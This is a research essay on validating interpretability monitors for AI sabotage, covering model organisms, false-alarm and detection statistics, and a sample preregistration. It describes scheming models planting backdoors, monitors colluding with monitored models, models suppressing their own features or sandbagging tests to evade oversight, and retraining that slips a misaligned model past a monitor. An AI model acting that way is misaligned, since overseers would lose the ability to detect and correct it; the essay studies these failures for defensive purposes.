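The developer would test the monitor in a contest between two teams. A red team would train a model organism to sabotage its task in one context and behave well otherwise, and would try to hide the flaw from the developer's tests. If the tools find these model organisms, the developer has some reason to think they would also find a real saboteur. Grosse's example used three model organisms.

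### How could anyone find a high-concern feature?

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, who later developed Apollo's deception probe, asked how researchers would find these features. A sparse autoencoder learns a feature from examples of it activating, so it has almost nothing to learn from if the feature almost never activates in normal use.

Researchers would therefore have to get examples from somewhere else, and Goldowsky-Dill considered several sources:

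- They could train the autoencoder on an earlier version of the model, before its safety training, and hope that the same features exist in the final version.
- They could have the model read transcripts of harmful behaviour that it did not write.
- They could instruct the model to behave badly. But a safe model should refuse to do anything catastrophic even when told to, so this cannot be enough.
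- They could alter the activations to make the model misbehave, although it is unclear whether features learned from an altered model apply to the normal one.

Each of these depends on the feature working the same way in real use. Goldowsky-Dill thought researchers could gather enough evidence to call this likely, but would struggle to become highly confident. Medium-concern features are easier to test, since researchers can learn a deception feature from harmless role-play and then check whether it also activates in serious cases.

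Goldowsky-Dill also suggested working through specific scenarios, such as a scheming model that plants a backdoor in the company's server code, or a monitoring model that colludes with the model it is supposed to watch. For each scenario, researchers would name the feature, describe the misaligned model and the catastrophic action, and explain how they would learn the feature, which would give them a good part of a preregistration.

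Grosse agreed that finding such features was an open problem and might be impossible. If no single feature is a good enough sign of bad intent, the developer could use a combination. For example, the monitor might go off if the "harmful plan" feature is active and the features for a fictional character's thoughts are not. This would prevent many false alarms from stories, but the monitor would miss a model that represents its own sabotage as playing a role. A developer that adopts the combined rule would have to test it on model organisms that do this.

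### Does sabotage require the feature?

Suppose that researchers do find a candidate. They can then remove it by ablation and see whether a model organism stops sabotaging its task. Barez and colleagues give a formula for this:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the feature / normal performance)

If an organism successfully sabotages 50 of 100 tasks normally and 2 of 100 without the feature, necessity is 1 − 2/50 = 0.96. The organism evidently relied on the feature in those tasks.

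One commenter on the sketch objected that this evidence falls well short of establishing Grosse's claim that no sabotage can happen unless the feature activates. Another combination of features might also produce sabotage, researchers might have overlooked a relevant feature, or the model might use a mechanism that does not divide neatly into features. The commenter expected the evidence to get weaker over time, because more capable models will be able to commit sabotage in more ways. The objection seems right, because an ablation tests one way that one model could commit sabotage, while Grosse's claim covers every way that a different model could.

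Removing a feature might also stop sabotage only because the feature helps with planning in general, so Barez and colleagues recommend measuring the effect on other behaviours too. A feature's activation strength doesn't establish its role in sabotage either. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites an earlier finding that activation strength predicted the effect of ablation much less accurately than a low-compute estimate of that effect did.

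Another commenter defended a weaker version of the claim. This commenter would be more than 80% confident that a feature would catch any particular sabotage attempt in real use if it proved necessary for sabotage in every case across a varied and realistic set of model organisms, and if researchers had found it with very little searching on those cases. But the commenter doubted that anyone would find such a feature, and worried that it would have too many false positives.

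The condition about very little searching matters because a long search can turn up features that pass by chance. Suppose a feature with no special connection to sabotage has a 1 in 100 chance of looking necessary in any one organism, and these chances are independent. An autoencoder with 30 million features, about as many as Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, would contain around 30 that look necessary in all three organisms (30,000,000 × 0.01³). A researcher who searched the whole list would be nearly certain to find one. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the feature using some organisms and testing it on others.

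### Putting a number on "a handful"

The withdrawal rule needs a count, a period and an expected number of false activations. Suppose that "a handful" means five, so the sixth activation triggers withdrawal, and that the developer counts activations over 10 million transcripts. If false activations occur independently at a low rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that a harmless model triggers the rule is

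P(more than 5) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + λ³/3! + λ⁴/4! + λ⁵/5!)

where λ is the expected number of false activations.

| False activations expected in 10 million transcripts | Chance that a harmless model is withdrawn |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% |
| 2.6 | 5% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 93% |

A detector that averages ten false activations in 10 million transcripts, or one in a million, would be extraordinarily good by current standards, but the rule would still withdraw a harmless model about 93% of the time. For that chance to be 5% or less, the detector must average no more than about 2.6 false activations in 10 million transcripts. A detector with the 1% false alarm rate common in deception research would average 100,000 false activations.

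The chance of withdrawal also depends heavily on the meaning of "a handful". With 10 false activations expected, it is 99% if the phrase means three and 42% if it means ten. If a developer chooses between these definitions after seeing seven activations, that choice determines whether it withdraws the model.

The counting period matters just as much. If the developer expects 2.6 false activations per 10 million transcripts and never resets the count, the chance of withdrawing a harmless model rises from 5% after the first 10 million transcripts to about 42% after 20 million. If the developer starts a new count every 10 million transcripts, the chance is 5% in each period and about 46% over twelve periods.

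Such a low rate is also hard to confirm before release. By the formula used for the deception detectors, the developer would need about 11.5 million harmless transcripts without a single activation to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 2.6 in 10 million. A monitor whose true rate was exactly 2.6 in 10 million would almost always fail this test. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 0.2 in 10 million.

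False activations may not be independent, either. If a popular prompt for writing thrillers activates the feature, the developer might see 50 activations in a day. Counting each user or prompt source only once would help, but the developer would need to specify this in advance.

The rule can also be too lenient, because it allows a real saboteur five attempts. Even with perfect detection, a model that needs only one successful act of sabotage could succeed before the sixth activation. A better rule would require the developer to withdraw the model after one activation that reviewers confirm as attempted sabotage, or after six activations of any kind. The six-activation limit would stop reviewers from explaining away one activation after another.

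### How many model organisms are enough?

The validation also needs a numerical criterion, and the formula for false alarm rates works for misses too. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 95% of flawed models, the developer needs to test it on 59 organisms with no misses, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. If the monitor misses one organism, the developer needs 93 in total. Both figures hold only if the organisms are independent random examples of flawed models.

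Nuclear engineers use the same numbers when they simulate an accident many times, with randomly varied inputs, to find out how bad it might get. After 59 simulations, they can be 95% confident that the worst result is at least as bad as 95% of all possible results. Hallee (2019), in *Non-parametric Statistical Safety Analysis Tools to Support ATR Conversion to LEU*, notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has accepted many analyses based on such methods. Hallee nevertheless recommended 153 simulations for a test reactor in Idaho, because relying on the worst of 59 results tends to exaggerate the danger considerably.

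A developer that tests only 59 organisms faces a similar problem, because one miss would fail even a very good monitor. The table shows how often a monitor with a true detection rate of 99% would pass at each of Hallee's sample sizes.

| Organisms tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a 99% monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

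All five rows support the same claim of at least 95% detection with 95% confidence. Testing more organisms mainly reduces the developer's risk that a good monitor will fail by chance.

The exercises developers have published are far smaller than this. Catching four out of four organisms shows, with 95% confidence, only that the detection rate is at least about 47% (0.05^(1/4)). For the three in Grosse's example, the figure would be about 37%. One commenter on the sketch guessed that, after three successes, the monitor would still have roughly a one in three chance of failing completely in real use.

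### Why even these bounds are optimistic

The calculation works for reactors because a computer draws the inputs at random from a distribution engineers have specified. Nobody can draw misaligned models at random. The population of interest is all the ways training might accidentally produce a saboteur, and researchers have no list of them, so they build the flaws they can think of and know how to train.

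A collection of organisms obtained in the ways Goldowsky-Dill suggested would be uneven. It seems feasible to train a model on poisoned data so that it misbehaves after a trigger, but difficult to produce a realistic schemer. A developer could also wait to catch a real model scheming and use that, which Goldowsky-Dill called a risky game. Grosse had no firm view on where the organisms should come from. Most would probably be models trained on poisoned data, and a monitor could do very well on those but fail on a schemer.

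Organisms are also not independent of each other. Suppose a developer makes 60 of them, ten from each of six training recipes. If organisms from the same recipe are always caught or missed together, the 60 provide only as much information as six. Catching all of them would support a detection rate of about 61%, not 95%. The right figure probably lies between the two, but the developer can't say where without measuring how similar the organisms are.

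Finally, a model organism trained to have a particular intention may not actually have it, a labelling problem that also affects deception detectors. A commenter suggested that capable organisms might cooperate to make their sabotage depend on one particular feature during the tests, so that a later model could avoid that feature. The commenter thought this would be hard for a model to do, but wanted developers to test for it.

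A bound of 95% therefore applies only to organisms like the ones tested. The developer can make it more informative by using many different recipes and having a separate team build the organisms, but it will not apply to real saboteurs, however many organisms the developer tests.

### A specimen registration

The following page shows how a developer could register the interpretability part of such a safety case. The model, the monitor and the choices are invented, and the numbers come from the calculations above.

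| Entry | Registered text |
|---|---|
| Claim | The "harmful plan" monitor activates during at least 95% of sabotage attempts by model organisms of the kinds listed in the annex. |
| Role in the safety case | Supports the subclaim that we would notice sabotage by Model M. We will not cite it as evidence that Model M has no hidden goals. |
| Measure | A team that did not build the monitor makes 93 organisms from at least 30 training recipes. We use none of them to choose features. We score one randomly selected sabotage attempt per organism, and count a detection only if the monitor activates before the attempt succeeds. We also run the monitor on 93 matched models without the flaw. In real use, we count activations per 10 million transcripts, with each user counted once. The archive contains the autoencoder, the list of features, the activation level and the code. |
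| Threshold | Validation: at most one miss, and activations on at most one of the unflawed models. Real use: no confirmed sabotage attempt, and at most five activations of any kind. |
| Inconclusive band | Two to eight misses. The safety case must then succeed without the monitor. Any new test needs new organisms and a new registration that mentions this one. |
| Failure branch | Nine or more misses, or activations on two or more unflawed models: we remove the monitor from the safety case and delay release until reviewers approve a replacement safeguard. One confirmed attempt, or a sixth activation, in real use: the Responsible Scaling Officer withdraws Model M within 24 hours and restores the previous model. If reviewers cannot explain an activation within seven days, it counts as confirmed. |
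| Who holds the record | An outside evaluator receives the full text and the archive before the other team releases the organisms. On the same day, we publish a redacted version and a hash of the full one. |
| Deviation log | We list every change with its date, its reason and whether anyone had seen the affected results. We list every version of Model M on which we ran the monitor. We delete nothing. |
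| Wording for a miss | "The monitor missed [number] of 93 organisms. Our registered limit was one. We no longer rely on it as evidence that we would notice sabotage, and we have taken the following action: [action]." |

The range of two to eight misses comes from the same calculation as the threshold. If the true detection rate were exactly 95%, the monitor would miss nine or more of 93 organisms only about 4% of the time, so nine misses are good evidence that the rate is lower. Two to eight misses are not enough evidence to conclude that the rate is above or below 95%. The developer gets no credit for an inconclusive result, so it has no incentive to run a test too small to reveal an inadequate detection rate.

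The matched models serve as a specificity control. Researchers might train model organisms on text about villains and conspiracies, and the monitor might respond to traces of that text. If it also activates on models trained on similar text without the flaw, it has not detected sabotage.

The developer has to archive the autoencoder itself because a new one trained on the same model may not contain the registered feature. Barez and colleagues list instability across random seeds among the known failures of these tools. The plan also has to specify how much of the detection humans will do. Otherwise, the developer could add human reviewers after a bad result. In the audit that caught all three Sonnet 4.5 saboteurs, Anthropic found that the automated agent alone exposed only one.

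The failure branch draws on *The Open-Box Fallacy*, an anonymous position paper on how institutions should authorise AI systems. The paper calls for predeclared triggers, a named decision-maker and a measured time from trigger to action. It treats the absence of any of these as a reason to withhold authorisation, however good the other evidence is. Such plans are uncommon even in a regulated field. The paper cites a review in which only 9% of documents for approved AI medical devices contained a prospective study of performance after release.

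The same paper argues against making interpretability the deciding condition for release. It cites a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information inside a model and the model's output behaviour. This is partly why the specimen's role entry is narrow. If the monitor passes, the developer may say that the monitor would probably notice certain kinds of sabotage, but the developer still needs other evidence that the model is safe.

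### Exploration and easy thresholds

Interpretability researchers may object that plans like this would stifle exploration, which is how they make most of their discoveries. Nobody could register a "harmful plan" monitor before finding a candidate feature, and Grosse describes finding one as an unsolved problem.

Only claims used in a safety case need to be registered. Researchers can explore freely on one set of model organisms and register the test when they want to use a result as evidence of safety. Some already set their criteria first, for other reasons. *Mechanist* (2026) describes an AI system that runs interpretability experiments with a library of 32 methods. Users specify the objective and the criteria for success, and the system finds features, designs interventions and evaluates the results. Saving those criteria with a date would take seconds. Because the system refines its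 explanations repeatedly, the record should include the number of attempts.

If someone exploring the model a week before release finds signs of a harmful plan, the developer should act on them even if nobody preregistered the analysis. Waiting for a confirmatory test makes sense only when the finding would make the developer less careful. Each confirmatory test also uses up a fresh set of model organisms, which researchers cannot use for exploration.

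A developer could also follow the whole procedure but set a low threshold. If it promised 80% detection instead of 95%, it would need only 14 organisms with no misses. Registration cannot prevent this, but it makes the choice easy to see, because any reader can work out what detection rate a sample supports.

A developer can derive the detection threshold from the threat, as it could for success rates on SHADE-Arena. If a plan needs five separate acts of sabotage, and the monitor has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it will catch at least one about 97% of the time, so 50% detection might be enough. If a plan needs only one act, even 95% could be too low. The independence assumption is doubtful here too, because a monitor that fails to recognise one kind of act will probably miss it every time.

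Easy model organisms are a more serious problem than easy thresholds, because readers cannot tell from a reported number how easy the organisms were. A developer could honestly report 93 detections out of 93 on flaws that any method would have found. Having a separate team build the organisms helps, as long as that team has an incentive to defeat the monitor. *The Open-Box Fallacy* proposes using several independent evaluators who use predeclared criteria and report their disagreements instead of averaging them. This part of the objection still holds to some extent, because there is no agreed scale of difficulty for model organisms.

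### Training against the monitor

A model could learn to avoid the monitor if the developer used the monitor's output in training. The developer would then see fewer activations even though the risk had not fallen. Grosse's sketches all include a precaution against training on the features that the safety case needs, and a developer can make this a dated commitment by registering it.

The pressure can also be indirect, without any training on the monitor's output. Suppose that every training run produces a misaligned model and that the monitor misses 5% of such models. A developer that retrains whenever the monitor activates has about a 40% chance of getting a misaligned model past it within ten runs (1 − 0.95^10). The specimen's deviation log therefore lists every version on which the developer ran the monitor. If the log shows that the released model was the tenth version and that the monitor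 activated on the other nine, the lack of activation on the tenth gives little reassurance.

A capable model might also suppress the feature by itself. In the sketch, Grosse assumed that a model could not work out how to manipulate its own activations without feedback, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify this assumption. A commenter proposed testing this with the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. Researchers would ask the model to write a travel guide to San Francisco that activates the feature as little as possible, and see how well it does. They could repeat the test on larger models to see whether the ability is growing.

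A developer could add this test to the registration and drop the claim if the model succeeds. But a model that can hide its thoughts might also deliberately do badly on the test. Preregistration can't prevent this, because it only records what the developer did to the monitor and the model.

### Secrecy and speed

Developers have reasons not to publish everything in such a plan. A list of monitored features could help someone disable the monitor, and a description of the model organisms could end up in the training data of later models.

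However, a registration does not have to be public to be binding. The developer can give the full text to an outside evaluator and publish only a hash. *The Open-Box Fallacy* similarly recommends publishing scoring rules and lists of failure types but keeping the tests confidential. Outsiders have also checked what a company withholds before. METR (2025) reviewed the redactions in Anthropic's pilot report and found that they were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately.

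The public would still have to trust the evaluator. If the developer can veto what the evaluator publishes, as Anthropic could in METR's later reviews, it could in principle suppress a report of a missed threshold. Their agreement should exempt the pass or fail verdict from that veto. With that condition, secrecy is a reason to redact parts of a registration rather than skip it.

The objection that this would take too long applies more to the testing than to the paperwork. Bowman reported that Anthropic's pilot report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. Adding one page to a project of that size would hardly delay it. Building 93 organisms from 30 recipes would take much longer, and the model might change several times before its release.

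Feakins and colleagues suggest part of an answer when they criticize AI safety cases that start when development ends. They argue that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A developer that followed this approach would register the monitor when it began training the model and build the organisms while training continued. It could keep one registration for a series of models, repeat the validation for each, and record the changes in the log.

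If a developer discovers a new kind of sabotage days before a release, it may only have time for a hurried, unregistered analysis. It can report that analysis as exploratory and give it less weight in the safety case. If the release depends on giving the analysis full weight, the developer should delay the release until it has run a preregistered test.
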